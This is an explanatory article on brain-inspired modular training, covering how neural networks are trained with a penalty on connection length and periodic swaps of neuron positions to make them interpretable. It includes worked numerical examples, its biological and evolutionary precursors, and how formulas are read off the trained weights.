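# Brain-inspired modular training: wiring-length penalties for interpretable neural networks

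## Why ordinary networks hide their structure, and what wiring costs might change

Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) trains an artificial neural network so that a drawing of the finished network shows what each part does. Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Seeing Is Believing* (2023). The method gives every neuron a position in space and penalizes connections according to their length. During training, neurons that work together tend to end up close together, and connections that contribute little fade away. The idea comes from brains, where long connections take more resources.

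BIMT is an example of interpretability by design, which means building or training a network so that people can understand it, rather than explaining an ordinary network after training.

### Neurons, layers and weights

The simplest kind of network is the multi-layer perceptron. It has an input layer that holds the data (such as the brightness of each pixel in an image), one or more hidden layers, and an output layer that holds the answer. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and each connection has a number called its weight. A hidden neuron multiplies each incoming value by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, adds another number called its bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve called the activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. A hidden layer therefore turns a list of inputs x into h = σ(Wx + b), where W is the table of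 weights, b is the list of biases, and σ is the activation function. The next layer does the same to h.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a set of examples, and gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, many thousands of times. This procedure does not specify how to divide the computation among the hidden neurons. Bullinaria (2001) reports in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* that processing is usually fully distributed across the hidden layer, with no separate groups forming on their own.

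### What it takes to read a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer how a trained network produces its outputs. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a researcher proposes internal variables, derives predictions from them, and tests those predictions by intervening on the network. Researchers usually study circuits, which are parts of the network that carry out an identifiable piece of its computation. If someone claims that six neurons compare two numbers, then disabling those six should destroy the comparison and leave other abilities intact.

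Circuits are hard to find partly because of superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes this as the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by storing them in overlapping combinations of neurons. This can work because most features are inactive on most inputs, so they seldom interfere with each other. But a single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things, so inspecting neurons one at a time reveals little. Researchers have tools for separating the overlapping features after training, but the same review reports that applying them to the largest models takes enormous amounts of computing. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, found research still limited to toy models and small fragments of larger networks. These limits are a reason to try training networks that are interpretable by default.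 *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) poses the open question of whether people can do this with little loss of performance.

Safety researchers want interpretable networks because tests of behaviour cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and a network may behave differently on others. In the podcast interview *Seeing is Believing with MIT's Ziming Liu*, Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, describes not knowing why AI systems do what they do as one of the biggest reasons to worry about more powerful ones. Liu and colleagues say they believe interpretable networks will make AI more controllable, more reliable and safer, though none of their experiments tests this. They add that the greater control itself needs regulation to prevent misuse.

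BIMT aims for two properties that should make circuits easier to find. Sparsity means having few active weights or neurons, which leaves less to read. Modularity means that neurons are densely connected within groups and sparsely connected between them, so a reader can study one group at a time. Newman's score Q measures modularity as the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected if connections were random. An algorithm searches for the division into groups with the highest Q. A network divided into two equal halves with no connections between them scores 0.5 for that division. A score near zero means that the groups are no denser than expected by chance.

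Q ignores the positions of neurons, so it does not measure anatomical modularity, which means that neurons with the same function lie close together in space. Functional modularity means that neurons fall into groups by what they compute, wherever they lie. A drawing of a network shows its anatomy, which the viewer hopes matches its function.

### Why the order of neurons makes no difference

Liu and colleagues offer a conjecture about why brains are modular and ordinary artificial networks are not. It turns on a symmetry.

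Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output for any input. Each neuron in the next layer still adds the same products, only in a different order. If P is the permutation matrix that reorders the layer, then replacing the incoming weights W₁ by PW₁, the biases b₁ by Pb₁ and the outgoing weights W₂ by W₂Pᵀ leaves the network's function unchanged, because the activation function σ acts on each neuron separately and PᵀP is the identity. The loss therefore stays the same. The standard penalties that engineers add to the loss to keep weights small also stay the same, because they are based on sums over the weights, which don't depend on order. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes many weights to zero, while the L2 penalty uses the sum of their squares.

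A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, all with the same loss and the same penalty. If the neurons form two groups of five, only 28,800 of those orderings, or one in 126, keep each group in one unbroken block. Ordinary training does not favor those orderings over the rest.

The symmetry explains why drawings of networks look untidy better than it explains why modules are missing. Reordering neurons doesn't change the pattern of connections, so Q is the same in every ordering, and a perfectly modular network could still look like a tangle. Liu and colleagues use evolution to explain the missing modules. They argue that a modular brain reacts faster because it handles some functions within a local area, which helps the animal survive, whereas a modular artificial network doesn't necessarily have a lower loss than a non-modular one. A penalty on connection length could help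 with both problems. The penalty is lower when cooperating neurons are side by side, and a connection between distant groups has to reduce the loss by enough to offset the penalty it adds.

### Wiring is expensive in brains

In a brain, the order of neurons matters a great deal because signals travel between them along axons. These fibres have to cross the whole distance, and they use energy, take up volume and cause delay. The idea that the structure of nerve fibres saves space, time and matter is more than a century old, and *Wiring Economy of Pyramidal Cells in the Juvenile Rat Somatosensory Cortex* credits it to the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal.

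In *Wiring Optimization in Cortical Circuits*, Chklovskii, Schikorski and Stevens (2002) report that a cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 100,000 neurons, a billion synapses (the contacts between neurons) and four kilometres of axon. Thicker axons conduct faster, with speed growing as the square root of diameter, but they also push everything else apart, so each signal has further to go. The researchers calculated that delays are shortest when axons and dendrites (the fibres that receive signals) together fill three fifths of the tissue. Electron microscope images of three regions of mouse cortex gave an average of 0.585, statistically indistinguishable from the prediction. They caution that evolution may have optimised some other property, with the three-fifths figure as a side effect.

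Real nervous systems do not use as little wire as possible, though. *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network* reports a layout for 277 of the worm's neurons that needs 48 per cent less wiring than the real one, found by swapping the positions of two neurons at a time on a computer. The likely reason for the extra wiring, according to *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths*, is that long connections act as shortcuts. When researchers rewired biological networks to minimize wiring length, signals needed more steps to get from one neuron to another. Evolution seems to have balanced shorter wiring against other needs, and anyone who applies the principle to artificial networks has to decide how heavily to penalize wiring length.

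### Early simulations with short connections

Researchers had linked short wiring to modules well before BIMT. In *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections* (1992), Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan simulated networks that learned under a preference for short-range connections. The networks tended to split tasks into subtasks, and their neurons came to respond to local regions of the input.

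One of Jacobs and Jordan's tasks was "what and where". In its standard form, a network receives a 25-pixel image showing one of nine patterns in one of nine places, and must identify both. Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000), in *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, objected that separate modules for the two questions appeared only because Jacobs and Jordan had fixed the neurons' locations in a way that favoured such modules. Later work gives this objection some support. Bullinaria's *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems* describes simulations of growing neural tissue in which modules arose only when the researchers both limited the length of connections and placed the output neurons for the two tasks far enough apart.

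A second complaint in the literature is that the 1992 result failed to replicate with other learning algorithms. The work usually cited for this, Bullinaria (2001), does not quite fit, because its simulations do not include neuron positions or connection lengths. Instead, a population of networks evolves its own division of hidden neurons between the two tasks. Modules emerge when the networks learn from the sum of squared errors, but disappear under cross-entropy, a different error measure that also gives better learning. These results are a reason to doubt that modules always help a network learn, but they provide little evidence about what a preference for short connections would do.

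Bullinaria later found that modules can arise without any geometry. The experiment evolved networks with 72 hidden neurons and capped the proportion of possible connections each network could have. Without a cap, the evolved networks were entirely non-modular. As the cap dropped to one half, the number of hidden neurons serving both tasks fell almost linearly, and below one half it stayed near zero.

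### The 2013 evolution experiment

BIMT builds on an experiment in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013), which investigated why biological networks are modular. The leading explanation was that environments keep changing while their subproblems stay the same, which favours organisms with reusable parts. Clune and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that modules are a by-product of selection for less wiring.

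Their main task used an artificial retina of eight pixels. Certain patterns count as objects on the left half, slightly different ones count on the right half, and the network has to detect whether both sides contain an object. It can check each side separately and then combine the two answers, so the task divides naturally into parts. The networks had three hidden layers with at most eight, four and two neurons, and their weights were small whole numbers. In each trial, a population of 1,000 networks reproduced with random mutations for 25,000 generations, without gradient descent, and better networks tended to leave more offspring.

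Clune and colleagues ran 50 trials in which selection depended only on how many of the 256 possible patterns a network answered correctly, and 50 in which it also depended on connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. They included cost in selection only a quarter of the time, so that accuracy stayed the stronger pressure. Before computing the cost, they placed the hidden neurons wherever the wiring would be shortest, keeping the inputs and outputs in fixed positions.

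| Best network of each trial | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of patterns answered correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Trials with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with a pair of neurons that solve the two sides perfectly | 0% | 39% |

The wiring penalty made the networks more accurate. Clune and colleagues suggest this is because penalized networks have fewer connections, and so fewer parameters to tune. When they changed the question from "both sides" to "either side", networks evolved with the penalty also adapted faster, in a median of 3 generations compared with 65 for those evolved without it.

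A further search helps explain the difference in modularity. The researchers looked for the most accurate network at every combination of wiring cost and modularity, and found perfect networks across the whole range, including tangled ones with high wiring costs. Selection for accuracy alone therefore does not favor modular networks, and Liu and colleagues later made a very similar argument about loss. Among the perfect networks with the lowest wiring costs, however, modularity rose as cost fell. Random deletion alone did not produce modular networks, even when mutations were ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one.

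Some of the control experiments bear on whether wiring costs can help interpret a network. Penalizing the number of connections, regardless of length, gave similar results. Shuffling the input positions so that left and right pixels were mixed together still gave a median Q of 0.35. Together with Bullinaria's cap, these results suggest that limiting the number of connections can produce much of the modularity, and that penalizing length might mainly make the layout neater. The wiring cost also raised modularity on a task with no natural parts, detecting whether any four pixels were on, though to a lower level than on the retina task. Modules in a network trained with a wiring cost are therefore, on their own, weak evidence that the problem itself has separate parts.

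Later work both extended and qualified this finding. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, found that a connection cost leads networks to evolve modules within modules, and that without it they don't, even when the task is hierarchical. Dehghani (2026), in *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, evolved recurrent networks, whose connections form loops, and selected them only for accurate prediction. Connection cost fell sharply over the generations, but modularity settled into a narrow middle band rather than rising steadily.

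### What BIMT's authors claimed as new

In the December 2023 journal version, Liu and colleagues name the evolutionary work as their inspiration and claim to be the first to combine a connection cost with gradient descent for interpretability. They describe the L1 penalty as standard, but claim as their own the weighting by length and the periodic swapping of two neurons' positions within a layer. They had already claimed both as new in the May 2023 preprint, whose abstract and introduction do not mention the evolutionary experiments.

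The claim needs all of its qualifiers, because Jacobs and Jordan had added a preference for short connections to networks that learn, rather than evolve, some thirty years earlier. The journal article does not cite them. They wanted to explain how a brain might develop modules, whereas BIMT uses the preference to make a trained network legible to people. That difference in aim is the stronger part of the case for BIMT's novelty.

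The switch from evolution to gradient descent also changed the penalty. Clune and colleagues penalized each connection for existing, whatever its weight, which suits mutations that add or delete connections. Gradient descent adjusts each weight a little at a time, so BIMT multiplies a connection's length by the absolute value of its weight. Any small reduction in the magnitude of a long connection's weight then lowers the penalty.

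## Placing the neurons, penalising length and swapping positions

BIMT adds neuron positions and a length penalty to ordinary training. Every few hundred steps, the program stops adjusting weights and searches for neurons to swap within each layer. The official code, KindXiaoming's *Brain-inspired Modular Training (BIMT)* on GitHub, has a separate notebook for each experiment, so the easiest way to start on a new problem is to copy the most similar notebook and change its settings.

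### Coordinates and lengths

The simplest layout is flat, like a diagram on a page. Each layer is a row, and neighbouring rows lie a distance y* apart. The neurons in a row spread evenly over a width A, so neuron j in a row of n has the horizontal coordinate x = Aj/n. In the journal version of their paper, Liu and colleagues define the length of a connection between horizontal coordinates x and x′ as

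d = |x − x′| + y*

The first term is the sideways displacement, and y* is the gap between rows, which every connection crosses. With A = 2 and y* = 0.5, a straight connection has length 0.5 and a connection displaced sideways by 1 has length 1.5.

Straight-line distance, √((x − x′)² + y*²), would also work, and Liu and colleagues mention it as an alternative. The choice matters most for nearly straight connections. When y* is 0.5, a displacement of 0.1 raises the sum from 0.5 to 0.6 but raises the straight-line distance only to 0.51. The sum therefore pushes cooperating neurons more strongly to line up exactly.

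The May 2023 preprint has a different formula, d = A|x − x′| + y*, although x already contains the factor A. Code that uses this formula applies A twice, so with A = 2 a connection with |x − x′| = 1 gets length 2.5 instead of 1.5. The journal version corrects this.

If j counts from 1 in the coordinate formula, the last neuron in every row lies at x = A, so a single output neuron sits at the right-hand edge. The penalty then favours hidden neurons near that edge, although this has nothing to do with the task. Centring every row avoids this.

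### Adding the lengths to the loss

The weight cost ℓw is the sum of d|w| over all connections. The bias cost ℓb is the sum of y*|b| over all neurons. A bias belongs to one neuron and has no sideways extent, so its cost is the same as that of a straight connection of equal size. The total loss is

ℓ = ℓpred + λ(ℓw + ℓb)

where ℓpred measures the prediction error and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

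When A is zero, all the neurons in a row share one horizontal coordinate and every connection has length y*. The penalty then reduces to the L1 penalty, λy* times the sum of the absolute weights and biases, which does not encourage connections between near neighbours.

*Biologically-Inspired Spatial Neural Networks* (2019) had already used an L1 penalty weighted by distance, in networks whose neurons have two-dimensional positions within each layer. This weakens Liu and colleagues' claim to have introduced length weighting. Neurons in the 2019 design can drift, so a second cost pushes them apart to prevent crowding. BIMT doesn't need this cost because its neurons only swap places on a fixed set of positions.

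### What the penalty does to a single weight

Suppose that the prediction loss for one weight is ½(w − w₀)², where w₀ is the value that would fit the data best. With the penalty, the weight minimizes

½(w − w₀)² + λd|w|

For positive w, the slope of this expression is w − w₀ + λd. If w₀ is larger than λd, the slope is zero at w = w₀ − λd, so the penalty lowers the weight at the minimum by λd. If w₀ is positive but no larger than λd, the slope is positive for every positive w, so the minimum is at w = 0.

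For example, let the preferred weight be 0.5, with λ = 0.3 and y* = 0.5. A straight connection has length 0.5, so its weight falls by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, leaving 0.35. A connection displaced by 2 has length 2.5, and since 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 is more than 0.5, its weight falls to zero. The weight first reaches zero at a displacement of about 1.17. In a row of width 2, connections to the far side therefore disappear, while those reaching a little over halfway across can remain with reduced weights.

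The average sideways displacement between two evenly filled rows of width 2 is about two thirds, so the average length is about 1.17. A plain L1 penalty of the same average strength would take 0.35 off every weight and leave 0.15, regardless of the connection's length. The length penalty takes less than that off short connections and more off long ones.

A real loss may curve more steeply around w₀. With curvature c, the penalty shrinks the weight by λd/c, so a long connection can survive if small changes in its weight raise the loss a lot. Weights also depend on one another, so shorter connections may take over a long connection's function as it fades.

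Ordinary gradient descent also doesn't bring a weight exactly to zero, because the penalty's slope changes sign there and the weight keeps overshooting by a small step in each direction. Liu and colleagues draw every weight in their connectivity graphs, after dividing it by the largest in its layer, and note that the graphs appear sparse because the eye cannot make out very thin lines. To count the active connections, a user has to choose a cutoff.

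*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applies the method to agents that navigate small grid worlds, but replaces the L1 penalty with log(d|w| + 1), after subtracting an adjustable constant from d. L1 penalises two weights of size w as much as one weight of size 2w, whereas the logarithm penalises the single larger weight less. The gradient of the new penalty with respect to |w| is λd/(d|w| + 1), which decreases as the weight grows, so the surviving connections shrink less than they would under L1.

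### Choosing the settings

A user has to choose five numbers: A, y*, λ, k and S. In each round of swaps, the program tries to move k neurons per layer, and the rounds are S training steps apart.

One of the other three is redundant, because multiplying λ by some factor while dividing A and y* by the same factor leaves the penalty unchanged. Only λy* and A/y* matter. Liu and colleagues point out that y* can therefore be set to 1 without loss of generality, but their experiments use 0.1 or 0.5, so their values of λ have to be converted before they can be compared. All the experiments in the table use A = 2 and S = 200.

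| Task | y* | λ during training | Peak λ, converted to y* = 1 | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting formulas | 0.1 | 0.001, then 0.01, then 0.001 | 0.001 | 6 |
| Modular addition and combining permutations | 0.5 | 0.1, then 1, then 0.1 | 0.5 | 30 |
| Regression with a small transformer, and images of digits | 0.5 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, then 0.3 | 0.15 | 30 |

The converted peaks differ by a factor of 500, partly because the middle row uses cross-entropy loss and the others use squared error. Still, the range is too wide for any of these values to serve as a default. In Entropy's *Peer-Review Record* (2023), the published exchange between the journal's referees and the authors, one reviewer had to ask for the values of λ and A so that others could reproduce the experiments. Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann, who used BIMT as a baseline in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*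 (2026), tried 32 combinations of settings for every target function and training-set size and kept the one with the lowest validation error. That search is reasonable for small networks but would take a lot of compute for large ones.

The ratio A/y* sets how strongly the penalty favours short connections over long ones. In the flat layout with y* = 0.1, a connection displaced by 2 is penalised 21 times as much per unit of weight as a straight one. With y* = 0.5, it is penalised five times as much. Lowering A weakens this preference, but it also weakens the whole penalty because it reduces the average connection length. At y* = 0.5, going from A = 2 to A = 0 cuts the average length from about 1.17 to 0.5. A fair comparison with plain L1 therefore requires retuning λ.

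On the formula tasks, λ is 0.001 for 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 for the last 5,000. The low initial value lets the network learn useful weights before the penalty begins to remove them. Most of the removal happens in the middle phase. In the final phase, the weaker penalty lets the remaining weights grow back somewhat. In the single-weight example, lowering λ from 0.3 to 0.03 raises the straight connection from 0.35 to 0.485.

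In that example the long connection would also come back, to 0.425. In a real network there is often less pressure for it to recover, because other connections may already perform its function. A hidden neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights have all shrunk to near zero also has almost no way to recover. The gradient for its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights. The gradient for its outgoing weights is proportional to its activation, which is also near zero because SiLU, the activation function in the formula experiments, is zero at zero.

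Soligo and colleagues made the removal permanent. They raised the penalty from zero to its full strength between 20 and 30 per cent of the way through the main training run. After that run, they deleted weights and neurons smaller than 1 per cent of the largest in the layer, then trained the rest with no penalty. They report that this improved both the agents' performance and the modularity of the networks. In the last row of the table, by contrast, λ only rises, so the final weights are still reduced by the full penalty.

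### Why gradient descent cannot rearrange the neurons

The length penalty depends on where each neuron starts. A hidden neuron on the left may depend on inputs on the right, which makes its connections long and heavily penalised. The penalty would be lower if a neuron on the right computed the same function, but gradient descent has trouble reaching that solution.

Suppose the neuron on the right has weights close to zero. To take over some of the work, it must grow both an incoming and an outgoing weight. If each grows to a small size ε, the signal through the neuron is proportional to their product, ε², while the penalty on them is proportional to ε. When ε is 0.01, ε² is 0.0001. Each small step towards the better arrangement therefore adds more to the total loss than it removes, and the long connections stay. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of training methods, the network trained with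 the length penalty but no swaps still contained such connections.

A swap avoids the problem by moving the whole neuron at once, including its weights and bias. Reordering a layer changes neither the prediction loss nor the bias cost, so the program only has to check whether ℓw falls.

An example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons P and Q, and two outputs. Each row has positions at x = 1 and x = 2, and y* is 0.5. P starts on the left, although it connects mostly to input 2 and output 2 on the right. Q starts on the right but connects to input 1 and output 1 on the left.

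| Connection | Weight | Length before | Length after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 2 to P | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Input 1 to P | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| P to output 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Input 1 to Q | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Q to output 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | | 3.95 | 1.45 |

Ignoring biases, output 2 is 0.6σ(0.8x₂ + 0.1x₁) before and after the swap, but with λ = 0.3, the penalty falls from 1.185 to 0.435.

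The swap also affects later training, because the length penalty now pushes the four strong weights towards zero only a third as hard, and the weak connection from input 1 to P three times as hard. Soligo and colleagues describe the same effect in their agents, where moving a neuron lowers the penalty for keeping the weights that matter most for performance. A swap can therefore alter the final network if it is made during training, but after training it only changes how the network is drawn.

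*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) uses a measure that can show how well a layout fits its weights. It adds up weight times distance, then compares this sum with the lowest possible sum, found by pairing the largest weights with the shortest distances, and the highest, found by pairing them with the longest. A score of 1 means the layout matches the lowest sum, and 0 means it matches the highest. The swap in the table raises the score from 0 to 1. Larger networks will usually score below 1 even in their best order, because moving a neuron moves all of its connections.

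### How the program looks for swaps

A layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, which is too many to try. Liu and colleagues instead use a shortcut that goes through each layer every S steps, as follows.

1. It gives each neuron an importance score, the sum of the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights. In the example above, P scores 1.5 and Q scores 1.2.
2. It picks the k neurons with the highest scores.
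3. For each of these, it works out how ℓw would change if the neuron traded places with each other neuron in the layer.
4. It makes the trade that lowers ℓw most, or none if no trade lowers it.

By default, the program also swaps input and output neurons, so related inputs can end up next to each other. Reordering the inputs changes only their positions, as long as each keeps its own data.

Restricting the search to k neurons makes more sense as training goes on. Once most weights are near zero, a few high-scoring neurons account for nearly all the wiring penalty, and moving an unimportant neuron hardly changes it. When it swaps two neurons, the program also needs to exchange the running averages of past gradients that Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, keeps for every weight. Otherwise, the first steps after a swap use the wrong neuron's history.

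With n neurons per layer and L layers, Liu and colleagues give the computation for a round of swaps as O(nkL), meaning that it grows in proportion to n × k × L. The number of swaps to consider does grow this way, and with n = 100 and k = 30 there are 2,970 per layer. But to evaluate each swap, the program must also add up the changed lengths of the connections involved, and the number of connections grows with n too, so the total arithmetic grows more like n²kL. At S = 200, a run of 20,000 steps includes about 100 rounds, which take little computation for small networks.

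The search is greedy, so it can stop at an order that no single swap improves, even though moving three neurons around in a cycle would. An exact method can find the best order for one layer at a time while the neighbouring layers stay fixed. Connections run only between layers, so how much a neuron adds to the length penalty in a given position doesn't depend on how the rest of its layer is arranged. Finding the best order is therefore a standard assignment problem, which known algorithms solve in time proportional to the cube of the layer's size.

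In the evolutionary experiments that inspired BIMT, Mengistu and colleagues could compute the best positions for the hidden neurons exactly, without a search, because their cost used squared lengths. The best place for a hidden neuron is then the average position of the neurons it connects to, so the whole layout comes from a set of linear equations. BIMT gives up this exact solution to keep neurons in evenly spaced rows, where they cannot overlap.

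### Testing the length weighting and the swaps separately

Liu and colleagues compared five ways of training a network with two hidden layers. The network receives four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and has to output x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. One tidy solution is to compute the two products separately, then add them for one output and subtract them for the other.

The five methods were ordinary training with no penalty, L1 alone, L1 with length weighting ("local"), L1 with swaps, and all three together (BIMT). L1 alone gave a fairly sparse network without clear modules. Adding either length weighting or swaps made the connectivity graph reasonably easy to read. BIMT gave the simplest graph, with two parallel modules. Its test loss was higher than that of ordinary training but lower than that of L1 alone. The preprint describes the drop in performance from ordinary training as small, and the journal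 version calls it moderate.

The loss is lower than with L1, which fits the single-weight example, where the length penalty shrinks the weights of short connections less. But the comparison also depends on the λ used for each method, since L1's loss would increase with the strength of its penalty.

The second part of the comparison tested how much of each network was dispensable. Liu and colleagues set all weights and biases below a threshold size to zero and measured the test loss against the number of parameters left. Raising the threshold step by step gave a curve for each method, and a good method keeps the loss low with few parameters. BIMT and L1 with length weighting gave the best curves, better than plain L1, which is a standard way to prepare a network for this kind of pruning.

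So the swaps contributed little or nothing to pruning. This is expected in the version without length weighting, because gradient descent there uses a plain L1 penalty, which doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. The swaps reduce a length-weighted penalty, but that penalty isn't used to adjust the weights. Apart from numerical details, this version should therefore produce the same network as L1 alone, with only the order of the neurons in the graph improved.

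At least on this task, the length weighting and the swaps have fairly clear roles. The length weighting changes which connections survive, and the swaps arrange the surviving neurons so that a person can follow them. When the length weighting is on, swaps can also affect which connections survive, but the pruning curves show no obvious gain from this.

The evidence for legibility is weaker than the evidence for sparsity. Liu and colleagues judged the graphs by eye, on one small problem they had chosen for its structure. Soligo and colleagues provide some independent support, as their grid-world agents had less modular networks when they removed either the distance weighting or the swaps. They used a logarithmic penalty, so their result supports combining distance weighting with swaps in general, rather than BIMT's exact formula.

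Neither comparison explains the loss in accuracy. In a reply to a reviewer in Entropy's record, Liu and colleagues acknowledged that BIMT encourages sparsity and modularity at the same time, and that they could not tell which was responsible. Separating the two would require comparing networks with the same number of active connections but different degrees of modularity.

### When the layout is wrong

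The user chooses the geometry before training, and a bad choice can hide structure or create it. For example, if the user lays out an image's pixels in a single row, vertically adjacent pixels end up a whole image-width apart, and the penalty discourages the network from combining them. Liu and colleagues therefore arrange image networks in three dimensions and keep the pixels in place. They accept that choosing a geometry may require prior knowledge of the task, but suggest that this could be an advantage for neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain), where wires have physical lengths.

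Fixing the positions of the inputs and outputs also raises the objection that Di Ferdinando and colleagues made to Jacobs and Jordan's work, that the researchers had built the modules into the positions. Letting the inputs and outputs swap positions answers much of this objection. In Soligo and colleagues' agents, the inputs for each direction of movement ended up beside the actions for that direction, although nobody had placed them there. A user who fixes the order of the inputs and outputs loses this evidence, because any alignment may then come from that order.

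Width causes a less visible problem, because the coordinate formula gives every row the same width A, however many neurons it holds. With A = 2, a row of 1,000 neurons has a spacing of 0.002, so a module of 50 neurons covers only 0.1. Distances inside the module are small compared with a y* of 0.5, so they hardly affect the penalty. The penalty can still separate one side of the network from the other, but it does little to organize the neurons within a module. A larger A would help, but it would also increase the penalty on everything else unless the user lowered λ. One of the journal's reviewers doubted that the placement and swapping would scale to larger networks, and this problem is one reason they might not. Zhou and colleagues instead let the network learn its neurons' positions during training.

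Tangles are a problem even in a well-chosen geometry. Liu writes in the blog post *Symbolic Regreesion?* that swaps are meant to avoid "topological issues", but Liu and colleagues concede in the journal version that swaps within one layer cannot fix tangles that extend across several.

For example, suppose a network has two hidden layers, each with neurons at x = 1 and x = 2, and its inputs and outputs are fixed in place. One chain of connections runs from the left input to the left output through the right-hand neuron of each hidden layer. The other runs from the right input to the right output through the left-hand neurons. In each chain, the outer connections have weight 0.5 and the middle one has weight 0.8.

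Each chain moves sideways by 1 twice, with a penalty of 0.5 each time, so the two chains have a total sideways penalty of 2.0. Swapping the neurons in the first hidden layer straightens the first connections but makes the heavier middle ones cross, which raises the penalty to 2.6. Swapping only those in the second hidden layer also raises it to 2.6. Swapping the neurons in both layers would reduce the penalty to zero, but the program considers one layer at a time and rejects each swap because it raises the penalty on its own.

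Swapping positions removes this tangle if the inputs and outputs can move. Swapping the inputs lowers the wiring-length penalty to 1.0, and then swapping the outputs lowers it to zero. But the same tangle can persist deep inside a larger network, where strong connections on both sides mean that any swap within a single layer raises the penalty. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, allow fewer swaps in their attention layers, so there are fewer ways to remove a tangle there.

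An untidy graph can also mean that the network has no clear modules. *KAN 2.0* (2024) applies the same swapping method to ordinary networks and to Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), in which each connection carries a learned function of one variable. One of its tasks is hierarchical majority voting, where groups of inputs vote and then the groups' results vote. The ordinary network showed some grouping in its first layer, but its overall structure was unclear before and after the swaps. Newman's score Q, which ignores position, can help distinguish a poor layout from a lack of modules. If Q is high and the graph still looks tangled, the layout is a likely cause and a better search might help. If Q is low, the user has to change the training.

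## Reading a formula or a decision rule from the trained network

A connectivity graph shows which neurons matter and how they connect. To find out what they compute, a reader has to examine the weights and work out the function they implement. Liu and colleagues do this for three sets of formulas, a small classification problem and images of handwritten digits.

### What the lines mean

Each line in Liu and colleagues' graphs represents one weight, blue if it is positive and red if it is negative. Line thickness is relative to the largest weight in the layer, so it is only comparable within a layer. If the largest weight is 5 in the first layer and 0.5 in the second, a line half as thick as the thickest represents 2.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. A single large weight also makes the other lines in its layer look thin. If one weight is 10 and twenty others are 0.5, the lines for those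 twenty are a twentieth as thick, although together they can carry as much signal as the large one.

A user can check whether the weights too small to see in the graph still matter by setting them all to zero and running the network again. Liu told The Cognitive Revolution that this did not affect the output of the formula networks. The test is quick and worth repeating on any new network before interpreting its graph.

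A thin line, which marks a small weight, can also matter if a thick one follows it. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, describe "copy gates", neurons that pass a value on almost unchanged. A tiny incoming weight keeps the neuron within a short stretch of its smooth activation function, where the curve is nearly straight, and a large outgoing weight restores the value's original size. The length penalty makes extreme cases unlikely. On connections of equal length, weights of 0.1 and 10 have about five times the penalty of two weights of 1, although the product is the same.

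The lines don't show biases, which determine the part of the activation function that a neuron uses. The program also swaps inputs by default, so the bottom row may be out of its original order and the labels need checking first.

### Two formulas in two halves

In the independence task, the network receives four numbers between −1 and 1 and has to output

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

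Liu interleaved the inputs so that the two groups started out crossed. After training, x₂ and x₄ were on one side, connected only to y₁, and x₁ and x₃ were on the other, connected only to y₂.

A reader who knew nothing about the formulas could conclude from this graph that y₁ doesn't depend on x₁ or x₃. The graph cannot show whether y₁ contains x₂² or some other function of x₂. For that, Liu and colleagues wrote out the remaining weights and biases. The activation function is SiLU, σ(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is close to zero for very negative z, close to z for large positive z, and curved in between. For the square, they obtained

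x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x)

At x = 1, σ(1.53) is 1.53/(1 + 0.217) = 1.258. Multiplying by 1.84 gives 2.314, and subtracting 1.33 leaves 0.984, so the error is −0.016. The table also includes a second approximation, from the feature-sharing network discussed below.

| x | x² | Independence network | Feature-sharing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.829 | 0.975 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.218 | 0.246 |
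| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.296 | 0.244 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.984 | 0.985 |

The first approximation is worst at x = −1, where it is too low by 0.17. Its root-mean-square error over the whole range is about 0.05.

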